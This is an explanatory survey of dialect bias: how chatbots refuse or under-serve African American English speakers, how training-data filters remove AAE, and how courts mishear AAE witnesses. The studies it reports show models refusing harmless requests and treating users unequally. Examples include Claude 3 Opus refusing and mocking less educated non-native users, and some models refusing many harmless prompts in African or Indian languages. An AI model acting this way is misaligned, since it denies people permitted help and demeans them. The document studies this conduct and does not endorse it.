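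These models are old, but *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) repeated the test on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, which complied with 17.0 percent of the original requests. Among the 20 rewordings, its compliance was highest for slang, at 26.1 percent, so dialect can't have raised it by more than 9.1 points.

*Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?*, a small pilot, also found little effect. It tested Qwen2.5-14B on SAE prompts and on AAE versions written by GPT-5.1, and used GPT-4o to score how well the replies matched human values. The scores were nearly identical for the two dialects. The author then trained a version of the model to give bad medical advice to AAE users and good advice to SAE users. Its scores on AAE prompts became much worse, so the model could distinguish the dialects well enough to treat them differently.

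### What users say about themselves

Studies in which the prompt describes the user have found larger effects. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested chat models on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with and without a short biography of the user before each question. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11 percent of the questions when the biography described a less educated user who was not a native English speaker, compared with 3.61 percent when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3-8B showed no such increase.

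The researchers also read the refusals and judged 43.74 percent of Claude's replies to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1 percent for highly educated users. Some replies imitated broken English. Claude refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on topics such as nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks.

The questions were in standard English, so these results concern what a biography says about the user, not how the user writes. A model might draw similar conclusions about education from dialect, but the experiment did not test that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies, many of them written by a language model, were caricatures that may have exaggerated the effect.

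*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that ChatGPT refused self-described fans of one American football team, the Los Angeles Chargers, more often than fans of another, the Philadelphia Eagles. The difference was 5 percent for requests for censored information, 7 percent for right-leaning political requests and 10 percent for left-leaning ones. ChatGPT treated Dallas Cowboys fans, who are among the most conservative, much like users who said they were conservative, so its responses to fans may have depended on the politics it associated with their teams.

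More recent work suggests that such effects depend heavily on the model. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested 16 open models with 15 identities. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87 percent of the time, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1 percent of the time. But refusals rose between generations of Google's Gemma, from 0.2 percent in Gemma 7B to 13 percent in Gemma 2 9B.

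The prompts asked how a person of a given identity, such as "a Black person", would label a text, so the identity was not the user's own. Across tasks and models, the average refusal rate was 14.7 percent for a Black identity, 12.3 percent for a white one and about 4.5 percent for "a woman". The rate also varied by race, since it was no more than about 8 percent for an Asian identity.

In a related study, *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2026) found that models refuse to write harmful content about some groups more readily than about others. This difference affects which groups are protected from abuse, whatever dialect the user writes in.

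### Worse service without a refusal

A chatbot can serve dialect speakers poorly without refusing their requests. Harvey and colleagues call it a quality-of-service harm when a system works less well for some people than for others. In their audit method, researchers generate realistic user questions, express them in several dialects, and compare how useful the answers are. Auditors only need to be able to send the chatbot messages, so outsiders can test commercial products without the company's help.

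Harvey and colleagues tried the method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in nonstandard dialects, and typos made the problem worse. Counting refusals would miss these poor answers. Tests with clean text may also understate the problem, since people often make typos. However, the dialect questions came from rules like those in Multi-VALUE, so they share the weaknesses of other converted text.

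Research on other languages gives another reason to measure more than refusals. *TukaBench* (2026) found that models often refused nearly half of harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and African languages, but gave more incoherent or off-target replies to prompts in African languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports generally low refusal rates for safe prompts in African languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), one Mistral model refused 61.6 percent of harmless Punjabi prompts, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 refused few in any language. Results from one model or set of prompts may therefore not apply to another, and the same caution is sensible for dialects.

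### A test that would settle the question

Researchers could answer the question with existing methods. AAE speakers would write requests that they might send to a chatbot, and other writers would put them into equally casual SAE. For half of the pairs, the SAE version should be written first, so that the reworked text isn't always in the same dialect. Both versions should contain the same amount of swearing, and other AAE speakers should check that the two versions mean the same thing. The whole AAE request has to be in dialect, not just the instruction.

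The test needs both harmless and harmful requests to show whether a model is more cautious with AAE in general or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The most informative harmless requests are those that look dangerous. AAE speakers could rewrite the prompts in XSTest, an existing English test set with 250 safe prompts written to reveal exaggerated caution and 200 contrasting unsafe ones.

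People should judge the replies without knowing which dialect the user wrote in. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) gave human judgments of refusals priority over a model's whenever the two disagreed. The judges should also record more than whether the model complied. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separately classifies whether a reply complies, what reason it gives and how explicitly it refuses. A study of dialect would also need separate categories for misunderstandings and reasonable requests for clarification.

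The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose a model refuses 4 percent of the harmless requests only when they are written in AAE and 2 percent only when they are written in SAE. Researchers would need about 1,200 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting that two-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They should also send each request several times, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

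Finally, the test should cover current models as people use them, including any guard model that screens the conversation. Where possible, researchers should repeat it without the guard model to find out which component causes the refusals. Some chatbots also store personal details from earlier conversations. Running every pair with and without a stated identity would separate the effect of dialect from the effect of personal information about the user.

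## What do filters remove from training data?

Filters that choose web pages for training language models tend to remove AAE at a higher rate than white-aligned English. In the best-documented case, a list of banned words removed 42 percent of the pages classed as AAE and 6 percent of those classed as white-aligned. But AAE is rare even in lightly filtered collections, and much of the text that software labels as AAE in them is not AAE. Researchers have not yet shown how much better a model would understand AAE if developers kept the removed pages.

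Most training datasets start from Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Developers first keep only the pages that a program identifies as English, then apply other filters.

### Banned words

A blocklist is the simplest filter. C4, a dataset built from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, excludes every page, however long, that contained even one word from a public list. The list, originally written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, includes "sex" and the "-a" spelling of the n-word.

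*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist, using the Blodgett estimator to assign each page to its most likely group. The blocklist removed 42 percent of AAE pages, 32 percent of Hispanic-aligned pages and 6.2 percent of white-aligned pages. Of the remaining pages, 97.8 percent were white-aligned and 0.07 percent were AAE.

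Many of the removed pages were harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of them by topic and found that only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other pages concerned medicine, science or law. They did not report how many of the removed AAE pages were harmless.

The blocklist removed about 30 million pages, far fewer than C4's other rules did. Those rules, which include deleting lines that don't end in punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences, cut the collection from 1.1 billion pages to 395 million. They could easily affect casual writing in any dialect, but Dodge and colleagues measured the effect on dialects only for the blocklist.

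### Toxicity and quality scores

Newer collections rely more on classifiers. To build Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens, researchers trained small toxicity classifiers on labelled online comments and deleted every sentence that scored above a cut-off. According to *Dolma* (2024), a cut-off of 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent of the text, and a cut-off of 0.0004 removed 29.1 to 34.9 percent. The lower cut-off generally produced better test models, but the team chose the higher one to keep enough text. At the lower cut-off, a dialect feature could have caused a sentence to be deleted by raising its score only slightly.

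OpenAI trained GPT-3's quality classifier using books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit as examples of good text, and random web pages as the contrast. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

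Each of these effects was modest. A doubling of local home values raised a school's average score by one percentage point, and all the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Topic mattered more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than pieces about food. Reliable and unreliable news outlets scored equally well, so the scores did not track accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues argue that treating any collection as "high quality" implies a language ideology, but their evidence concerns place and class, and they did not measure dialect.

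In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 filters on equal numbers of AAE-aligned and white-aligned pages from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection. Thirteen of the filters, including ones for language and toxicity, were more likely to remove the AAE-aligned pages. Two of the three exceptions were trained to treat Wikipedia as a model of good writing, so a preference for encyclopedic text doesn't always make a filter more likely to remove AAE.

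The pages in this test were not matched pairs. The AAE pages were about a third shorter on average, and Gururangan and colleagues found that the GPT-3 filter is more likely to keep longer texts. Subject matter may also have differed. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), a study of 10.3 million websites, found that some quality classifiers act much like topic filters. One widely used set of rules removed 47 percent of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19 percent from sites about law. A filter could therefore remove AAE pages because many are about music, without responding to the dialect.

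Quality filters can affect dialect more than toxicity filters can, because they usually remove more text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested filters on web text that mentioned well-known people. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1 percent of the mentions, while two quality classifiers removed 11 to 45 percent. The quality classifiers also kept most of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

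Small differences in removal rates between dialects can add up because developers apply several filters in a row. *Dolma* reports that its filters overlapped very little in what they removed. Suppose three independent filters each keep 90 percent of SAE pages and 80 percent of AAE pages. After all three, 73 percent of the SAE pages remain (0.9³) but only 51 percent of the AAE pages (0.8³).

### How much AAE is left

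Deas and colleagues used the Blodgett estimator to look for AAE in 12 collections. The table shows seven of them, and C4 without its blocklist.

| Collection | Share of documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, has the least African American English (AAE), and the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 has the most. But even RedPajama-v2 has fewer than two AAE documents per thousand. Most of the shortage must therefore come from what is on the web, what Common Crawl collects or the first steps of processing.

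These shares are probably too high, because the estimator was trained on tweets and makes many mistakes on web pages. Three AAE speakers with a background in linguistics checked 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of AAE in 45 percent of the texts that the estimator rated 50 to 60 percent likely to be AAE, but in only 23 percent of those it rated at 90 percent or above. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. About 60,000 C4 pages were rated at 50 percent or above, and the annotators' findings suggest that only roughly 25,000 of them contain any AAE. The same errors affect the 42 percent removal rate, since some of the pages used to calculate it were not in AAE.

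The annotators judged 51 percent of the C4 texts with AAE features unlikely to have been written by AAE speakers. Most of those looked machine-made, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). About 12 percent of the pages labelled AAE shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are a real use of AAE but a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot.

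The annotators also rated 24.5 percent of the AAE texts as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9 percent as inappropriate for a model to produce. These two figures are less reliable because the annotators agreed about stereotypes no more often than chance would predict, and about appropriateness only slightly more often than chance.

### Detoxification in 2021

Developers can also try to make a model less toxic after training it, a process called detoxification. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One trains the model further on harmless comments, two steer its word choices away from toxicity, and the last generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic.

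They measured the effect mainly with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = e^(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely tokens.

Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on harmless tweets in AAE and their white-aligned equivalents. Detoxification raised perplexity on both, but more on AAE. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets as on the equivalents, and under the strongest setting of one steering method, GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high. The gap grew with the strength of detoxification for every method they tested this way.

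Crowdworkers who compared continuations of the first halves of 100 tweets also found that the detoxified models' continuations were especially likely to be off topic when the opening was in AAE. They judged GeDi's continuation more relevant half as often after AAE openings as after white-aligned ones.

Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods rely on, because annotators often mistake AAE for abuse. This explanation fits the 2019 evidence on annotators, but Xu and colleagues did not test it by repeating the experiment with better labels.

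GPT-2 is long out of date, and researchers have rarely run the same test on newer detoxification methods. *UniDetox* (2025) compares several methods on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its main results cover toxicity, fluency, variety of wording and general knowledge, and none of these measures would reveal a loss specific to AAE.

### Does filtering feed on itself?

These findings suggest a possible feedback loop. Filters remove AAE from the training data, so the next model assigns it lower probability. Classifiers built on that model then misclassify AAE and remove more of it from the next dataset. Researchers have measured parts of this loop, but never the whole loop.

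The removal is well measured, and so is language models' difficulty in predicting AAE. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) found that DeepMind's Gopher models had higher perplexity on AAE-aligned tweets than on white-aligned ones at every size, and that the gap did not close as the models grew. *Paloma* (2023) found that a larger model predicted many kinds of words better than a smaller one did in white-aligned tweets but worse in AAE-aligned ones. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) hid phrases in matched texts and asked models to fill them in. Perplexity was generally higher for AAE, and the gap was widest for verb phrases, where habitual *be* and the missing copula occur.

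Filtering may be why models predict AAE poorly, but this is an inference. AAE is scarce even before filtering, and varied spelling makes tweets hard for any model to predict. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) sets a fairer standard, which is that a model should treat an AAE continuation of AAE text as more natural than an SAE one. A model could still fail this test for reasons other than filtering. To isolate the effect of filtering, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the removed AAE pages and one without.

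The closest thing to such a test concerns queer slang. *SLAyiNG* (2025) took sentences containing each slang term and compared how well a small model trained on Dolma predicted them with the scores Dolma's filters gave them. The results suggested that quality filters might explain why the slang is scarce in the training data, but that toxicity filters do not. This evidence is only correlational, and the results may differ for AAE.

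There is little direct evidence that a model's unfamiliarity with AAE makes classifiers worse at judging it. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites work by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text from training data made models worse at recognising toxicity. That result is for text in general, not dialect. In the typo experiment by Kim and colleagues, unfamiliarity explained only some of the errors that image-prompt filters made on dialect.

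The last step, further removal, is also an inference, and it can't apply to every filter. A blocklist doesn't change when language models do, and Dolma's toxicity classifiers were trained on labelled comments rather than a language model's output. The loop is more plausible where a language model grades the pages. FineWeb-Edu's filter, for example, was trained on ratings by Meta's Llama 3. But the tiny share of AAE in FineWeb-Edu is weak evidence of a loop, because few educational pages would be in AAE anyway.

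Outsiders can't check most leading models for this loop. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers now disclose less about their filters. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 were among those that didn't mention filtering out harmful text. Later training may not close the gap, since Yang found the signals from reward models too inconsistent to do so.

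### What unfiltered text would add

Developers have good reasons to filter. Much of the raw web is pornography, abuse or repeated menu text, and the Dolma team's test models did better on benchmarks when trained on filtered data. Filters also remove some of the worst imitations of AAE. Deas and colleagues' annotators found more stereotyped and inappropriate texts in the version of C4 made without the blocklist.

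Dropping the blocklist would be an inefficient way to recover dialect. By Deas and colleagues' counts, it would restore about 166,000 pages labelled AAE, many wrongly, and roughly 30 million others. If Dodge and colleagues' sample is typical, nearly a third of the restored pages would be largely sexual. Dodge and colleagues still advise against blocklists, because whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it and how.

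Toxic training text may do less harm than developers assume. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small models on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic at first but also made the toxicity easier to remove, with less damage to their other abilities. They did not measure effects on dialect, so a developer who followed this approach would still need to check for the losses that Xu and colleagues found.

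Developers could instead keep the filters and add better sources. Deas and colleagues tested transcripts of natural conversation from CORAAL, a collection of recordings of AAE speakers, and 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep these than AAE tweets or hip hop lyrics. But the 11,787 passages they used contain only about 700,000 words, while C4 has 156 billion tokens. A more lenient cut-off for AAE web pages would keep more text, but only if software could identify those pages reliably, which the Blodgett estimator can't. Developers could also retrain the toxicity classifiers on more balanced data.

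How much AAE the training data should include also depends on what the model needs it for. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. A model may therefore need enough AAE to understand its users, even if it doesn't reply in AAE. Deas and colleagues warn that gathering more AAE without its speakers' consent could expose private information or give models more caricatures to learn from.

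## How have courts misheard dialect speakers, and what did they try?

Courts have misheard dialect speakers in transcripts, police interviews and jury rooms. In one test, Philadelphia court reporters transcribed only 59.5 percent of spoken AAE sentences without error. Nearly a third of their transcriptions changed who did what, when or where. Judges and linguists have tried or proposed training, interpreters, expert checks and special directions to juries, but the main accounts of these remedies seldom include measurements of their effects.

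Court reporters do much the same job as the annotators who labelled tweets for toxicity classifiers. Both turn someone's words into a record, and the people who later rely on it may never hear or see the original.

### Twenty-seven court reporters and 83 sentences

In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested 27 court reporters, about a third of Philadelphia's official pool. Certifying organisations require 95 or 98 percent accuracy, but mainly test reporters on the speech of lawyers and judges.

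Nine native AAE speakers from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City each recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The sentences covered 13 features of the dialect, including habitual *be*, the missing copula and stressed *been*, which places an event in the distant past. *I been did my homework* means the speaker finished the homework long ago.

Each reporter heard a mix of voices. Every sentence played twice, loudly, followed by ten seconds of silence. The reporters transcribed each sentence and then paraphrased it in "classroom English", though paraphrasing is not part of their job.

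| Measure | Average result |
|---|---|
| Words transcribed correctly | 82.9% |
| Sentences transcribed without error | 59.5% |
| Transcriptions that changed who, what, when or where | 31% |
| Sentences paraphrased correctly | 33% |

The 27 reporters each transcribed 83 sentences, so 31 percent is about 700 transcriptions. According to Language Magazine, 11 percent of all the transcriptions made no sense.

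Word accuracy is a fairer comparison with the certification standard than sentence accuracy. Reporters got 17.1 percent of the words wrong, more than three times the 5 percent that a 95 percent standard allows. Sentence accuracy was lower partly because a single error makes the whole sentence count as wrong. The published examples average about six words. If errors were scattered at random, a reporter who got 95 percent of words right would transcribe about 74 percent of six-word sentences perfectly (0.95⁶). At the reporters' actual word accuracy of 82.9 percent, that would fall to 32 percent, far below the 59.5 percent they achieved. The errors must therefore have clustered, leaving many sentences perfect and others badly garbled.

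| Sentence | Meaning | Transcription |
|---|---|---|
| *he don't be in that neighborhood* | He isn't usually in that neighbourhood | *We going to be in this neighborhood* |
| *He be done gone to bed when I be getting off work* | He is usually in bed before I finish work | *He is going to bed when I get off work* |
| *That cop partner been got transferred* | The officer's partner moved long ago | *That cop partner, Ben, got transferred* |
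| *Mark sister friend been got married* | Mark's sister's friend married long ago | *Wallets is the friend big* |

The first transcription turns a statement that a man is usually absent into one that the speakers will be present. The second changes when the man went to bed, which could break an alibi. The last is less dangerous because any reader can see that something went wrong.

Transcribing a sentence and understanding it were separate skills. Some court reporters typed every word of a sentence correctly but paraphrased it wrongly, while a few did the opposite. Race, education and years on the job had no significant effect on performance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Black court reporters were better at paraphrasing, but they made up only about 26 percent of the sample, or seven people, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

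Many of the court reporters assumed the speakers were criminals, and many wished they spoke "better" English. These remarks fit standard language ideology, though a lack of training could also explain the errors. Jones and Kalbfeld stress that the reporters were professionals who wanted to improve and were not trying to distort the record.

The test was easier than court in some ways. The reporters said the audio was clearer than they were used to, and they often had time to spare. But the sentences came without context, and the reporters could not ask a speaker to repeat anything. Every sentence was also meant to test features of AAE, whereas a real witness may switch between AAE and something closer to SAE, so the error rate in an ordinary transcript could be lower.

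### Why errors stay in the record

Appeal judges depend on the written record. In *More Than What Meets the Ear*, Alger (2021) quotes a maxim of appellate law: "if it is not in the record, it did not happen." Federal law requires a verbatim record, yet lawyers and judges expect court reporters to tidy up ungrammatical speech. Tidying AAE can change its meaning. In *I was wondering when you tryna go*, "tryna" expresses intention, but one reporter in the Philadelphia study wrote "try and go", which suggests an attempt.

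In a New York case, a grand jury transcript quoted a witness as confessing that he "shot the dude". An accidental audio recording, which the rules normally forbid, showed that he had said "shut the door". Without it, the lawyers would have had nothing to check the transcript against. Alger does not say that the witness spoke AAE, so the case is evidence about transcripts rather than dialect.

### Rachel Jeantel's testimony

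Rachel Jeantel was the main prosecution witness at George Zimmerman's 2013 trial in Florida for killing 17-year-old Trayvon Martin. She had been on the phone with Martin until moments before his death. She testified that Martin was trying to get away from Zimmerman, which contradicted Zimmerman's account, but the jury acquitted him.

*Language and Linguistics on Trial* (Rickford and King, 2016) argues that the jury never gave Jeantel a proper hearing. She testified for nearly six hours, yet one juror later said that nobody mentioned her in more than 16 hours of deliberation. Another juror told CNN that Jeantel was hard to understand and not credible. When a juror interrupted the testimony to ask whether Jeantel had said "again" or "still", the judge said that jurors could not ask questions. The jurors had no transcript, and they did not ask the court to read back any of her testimony.

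Commentators called Jeantel's speech incoherent, but recordings show that it followed the rules of African American English (AAE). She left the *-s* off third-person verbs, as in *it make him hungry*, in 119 of 120 places. She left it off possessives in 107 of 113 places but off plurals in only 42 of 157. AAE speakers in earlier studies also dropped the plural ending much less often than the verb and possessive endings.

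The defence used an apparent contradiction, created by a faulty transcript, to discredit her. Before the trial, a prosecutor had asked whether she could tell who shouted "Get off!" during the struggle. The transcript has her answering, "I couldn't know Trayvon" and then "I couldn't hear Trayvon". A linguist who listened to a broadcast of the recording thought she had probably said, "I could an' it was Trayvon".

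Jeantel faced obstacles besides dialect. She spoke softly in a breathy, low-pitched voice, and the large courtroom had poor acoustics. Measurements showed little difference in loudness between her and the prosecutor, but her voice had more of its energy at low frequencies, which may have made it harder to follow. She also quoted Martin calling Zimmerman a "creepy-ass cracker", which offended the five white jurors. The juror who found Jeantel not credible still believed that Martin had probably used that phrase. Because this juror understood and accepted at least part of the testimony, unfamiliar grammar cannot fully explain why she rejected the rest.

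In their later essay *Language on Trial*, King and Rickford (2023) accept that no single factor explains the acquittal, and mention the choice of a murder charge and a jury that did not represent Martin's peers. The evidence supports their claim that jurors misheard and disregarded an important witness, but it cannot show that the jury would have convicted Zimmerman if it had understood every word.

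### The "lawyer dog" case

New Orleans police questioned Warren Demesme in October 2015 about allegations that he had sexually assaulted two girls. He told the detectives, "if y'all think I did it, I know that I didn't do it", and added, "so why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". In AAE, *dog* or *dawg* is a way of addressing someone, much like "man". The detectives kept questioning him, and prosecutors say that he then made admissions. Police must stop an interview when a suspect clearly asks for a lawyer, so his public defender asked the courts to exclude the admissions.

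Two lower courts refused, and in October 2017 the Louisiana Supreme Court rejected his appeal by six votes to one, as Rankin (2017) reported in *Suspect asks for 'lawyer dog'*. The court's entire order in *State v. Demesme* was "Writ denied." The words "lawyer dog" come from a separate opinion by one justice, Scott Crichton, who called the request "ambiguous and equivocal". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The suspect told police 'give me a lawyer dog.'* (2017) nevertheless presented the court's decision as a ruling that he had asked for a dog.

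Even Crichton may not have based his view on the word "dog". Under Louisiana law, police can continue questioning if a reasonable officer would have understood only that the suspect *might* want a lawyer. Crichton quoted the opening "if y'all think I did it" and cited a US Supreme Court case in which "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer" was not clear enough. Prosecutors had similarly argued that Demesme wanted a lawyer only if the officers thought he was guilty. They had also written his words without a comma before "dog", and Crichton adopted their punctuation.

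Alger argues that Crichton must have found the term itself ambiguous because he singled it out. That reading is reasonable, since the prosecutors' argument does not depend on the word. But the other justices in the majority gave no reasons, so the case does not show that the court denied Demesme a lawyer because it misunderstood AAE.

AAE grammar mattered more directly in *United States v. Arnold* (2007), where federal appeal judges had to interpret a statement to a 911 operator, *He finna shoot me* (*finna* means "about to"). A dissenting judge argued that the missing verb left it unclear whether the threat was present or past. AAE speakers can drop *is* but not *was*, so the sentence can only describe a present threat. The majority also read it as a present threat and allowed the statement as evidence.

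### How jurors understand and judge dialect

Small experiments have found that many people who do not speak AAE misunderstand it. Rickford and King describe a 1975 test in which 25 Black and 25 white participants interpreted sentences such as *She been married*, with stress on *been*, which means that she married long ago and is still married. On the first question, 23 Black participants and 8 white participants answered correctly. In a later pilot for the court reporter study, ten people who did not speak AAE were 45 percent accurate on 32 sentences, and 10 percent accurate on habitual *be* and stressed *been*. Six AAE speakers made no mistakes.

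There is less evidence that dialect changes verdicts. In *Dialect on trial*, Kurinec and Weaver (2019) had mock jurors read a summary of a criminal case and listen to a recording of a defence witness or, in a second experiment, the defendant. The speaker was either Black or white and used either AAE or standard English. In both experiments, the jurors considered the AAE speaker less professional and less educated.

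Mock jurors' lower ratings of a speaker's education did not reliably predict their verdicts. In at least one version of the case, jurors were more likely to convict the defendant when he spoke standard English. King and Rickford cite the paper as evidence that AAE leads to more guilty verdicts, but its abstract reports the opposite for the defendant. By contrast, the language models that Hofmann and colleagues tested convicted AAE speakers more often.

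Studies of other accents have found clearer effects on perceived guilt and credibility:

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, 2002 | 119 | A suspect seemed more guilty with a Birmingham accent than with a standard British one |
| Frumkin, 2007 | 174 undergraduates | An eyewitness seemed less credible and less accurate with a foreign accent |

In a newer British study, 180 people listened to recordings of ten accents. Some rated the speakers' character, while others rated how likely the speakers were to have committed crimes or done good deeds. The ABA Journal reports that listeners associated working-class accents with crime more often. These results make bias against AAE speakers plausible, but they cannot show how large it is, because attitudes to Birmingham or Lebanese accents may differ from attitudes to AAE. The 180 listeners also did not weigh any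 evidence about a real offence.

The British researchers are now drafting guidelines for voice parades, in which a witness tries to pick out a suspect's voice from several recordings. According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers support testing the recordings beforehand so that neither the suspect nor the other speakers sound unduly guilty. This test measures bias directly, but it is not evidence that the new procedure leads to fairer identifications.

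### Training court reporters

Jones and Kalbfeld recommend teaching court reporters about nonstandard dialects. Jones worked with the company CulturePoint to create a course on unfamiliar accents and grammar for people who transcribe speech. Alger suggests going further by requiring reporters to reach 95 percent accuracy on dialects common in their area, as they must for legal and medical terms.

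King has taught court reporters in Minnesota about AAE. They told her that they did not know its grammar and were unsure how to write it down. King and Rickford suggest that linguists develop an agreed set of spellings, which would help with the second problem.

None of these accounts gives reporters' accuracy before and after training. Researchers could measure it by playing reporters comparable sets of AAE sentences before and after a course, and doing the same with an untrained group. Rickford and King cite a 2012 study by Kang and Rubin as a success in reducing stereotyped judgments of Asian teaching assistants. The study suggests that listeners' attitudes can change, but not that a course will teach anyone to recognise stressed *been*. Training reporters also doesn't help jurors, who have to understand the testimony as they hear it.

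### Interpreters

In 2010 the US Drug Enforcement Administration advertised for nine translators of "Ebonics", another name for AAE, to help interpret wiretapped conversations. The agency evidently thought its investigators could misunderstand AAE. Witnesses and defendants who speak AAE do not get the same help, because federal law provides interpreters for people who speak "only or primarily a language other than English".

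Whether a court considers someone's speech a language or a dialect can affect whether they get an interpreter. In a 2003 New York case, the victim of an assault spoke Krio, an English-based creole from Sierra Leone. The defence objected to his interpreter, calling Krio "English with a bad accent". The judge allowed the interpreter because he considered Krio a separate language.

Interpreters have caught serious errors. In Britain, a police transcript quoted a Jamaican Creole speaker as saying, "I drop the gun, and then I run". An interpreter checked the recording and found that he had actually said *mi drap a groun*, meaning that he had fallen to the ground. In Australia, a lawyer challenged an Aboriginal witness who had described "a half moon", because the moon that night had not been half full. An interpreter knew that *half* could mean a small part and asked the witness to draw the moon.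 He drew a crescent, which supported his evidence.

Jones and colleagues nevertheless advise against interpreters for AAE speakers. According to Alger, they argue that appointing an interpreter could reinforce the belief that AAE is defective English, and that the official record would contain the interpreter's words instead of the witness's. Alger adds that courts would have to find and pay qualified interpreters, and that some speakers would find the offer demeaning. Rickford and King accept that last risk but want interpreters to be available to speakers who choose them.

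The Jamaican case suggests a way to avoid part of this disagreement. An interpreter who checks a recording can correct the transcript without speaking for the witness, so the witness's words stay on the record. The examples show that interpreters can prevent particular errors, but Rickford and King give no figures on how often interpreters do so or how many errors they introduce.

### Expert testimony and transcript checks

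Linguists can also explain a dialect to the court or check a transcript before jurors see it. Rickford and King found that a police transcript of a 2015 jail call had *I'm fitna be admitted*, which means "I'm about to be admitted", as "I'm fit to be admitted". The error changed a statement about timing into one about the speaker's condition.

King and Rickford urge linguists and AAE speakers to serve as expert witnesses. They also want jurors to receive transcripts that linguists have checked, although Minnesota court reporters warned that producing a readable transcript quickly would be difficult and could delay deliberations. The essay does not measure whether expert testimony changes jurors' understanding or verdicts. An experiment could give mock jurors the same AAE testimony with and without an expert's explanation, then test what they understood before asking for a verdict.

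### Aboriginal English in Australian courts

Australian judges have gone further than American ones in writing rules for a particular group of speakers. Aboriginal English differs from standard Australian English in vocabulary, grammar and how people respond to questions. A speaker may answer "yes" to be polite or to end an uncomfortable exchange, without agreeing with the questioner. Linguists call this gratuitous concurrence, and in a police interview it can look like a confession.

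In 1976, the Northern Territory Supreme Court set out the Anunga rules for police interviews with Aboriginal suspects. Under these rules, police should provide an interpreter for a suspect who is not fluent in English and avoid leading questions. They should also ask suspects to explain the right to silence in their own words, because answering "yes" does not show that a suspect understands it.

Justice Dean Mildren of the same court later drafted directions warning jurors not to draw the usual conclusions when an Aboriginal witness pauses, avoids eye contact or agrees readily with a lawyer. Unlike training for court reporters, these directions reach the people who decide the case.

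The linguist Diana Eades wrote a handbook in 1992 to explain Aboriginal English to lawyers. Three years later, in the Pinkenba case, police officers were accused of taking three Aboriginal boys from central Brisbane and leaving them in an industrial area. The officers' lawyers used the handbook's explanations against the boys, pressing them with questions that invited gratuitous concurrence, which means saying yes whether or not one agrees or understands. A magistrate dismissed the charges. Teaching lawyers about a dialect can therefore help those who want to exploit it, unless judges also stop unfair questioning.

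One hearing cannot show whether the handbook has done more harm than good. To measure the effect of the Anunga rules or Mildren's directions, researchers would have to compare similar interviews or trials with and without them.

### Recordings and automated transcripts

Many courts have replaced stenographers with digital recording, mainly to save money. The Marshall Project's *In Court, Where Are Siri and Alexa* (2019) reports that Utah saved $1.3 million a year by eliminating almost all its court reporters. People still typed up the recordings at that time, so human error remained a risk. But a recording lets lawyers check a disputed sentence, which is how the New York witness's supposed confession came to light.

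Transcription software trained on little AAE could make the same mistakes as court reporters. An overall accuracy figure would hide the problem if most of the test speakers used standard English, as certification tests do for human reporters. Courts could instead test the software on sentences like those from Philadelphia and count changes in meaning as well as wrong words.

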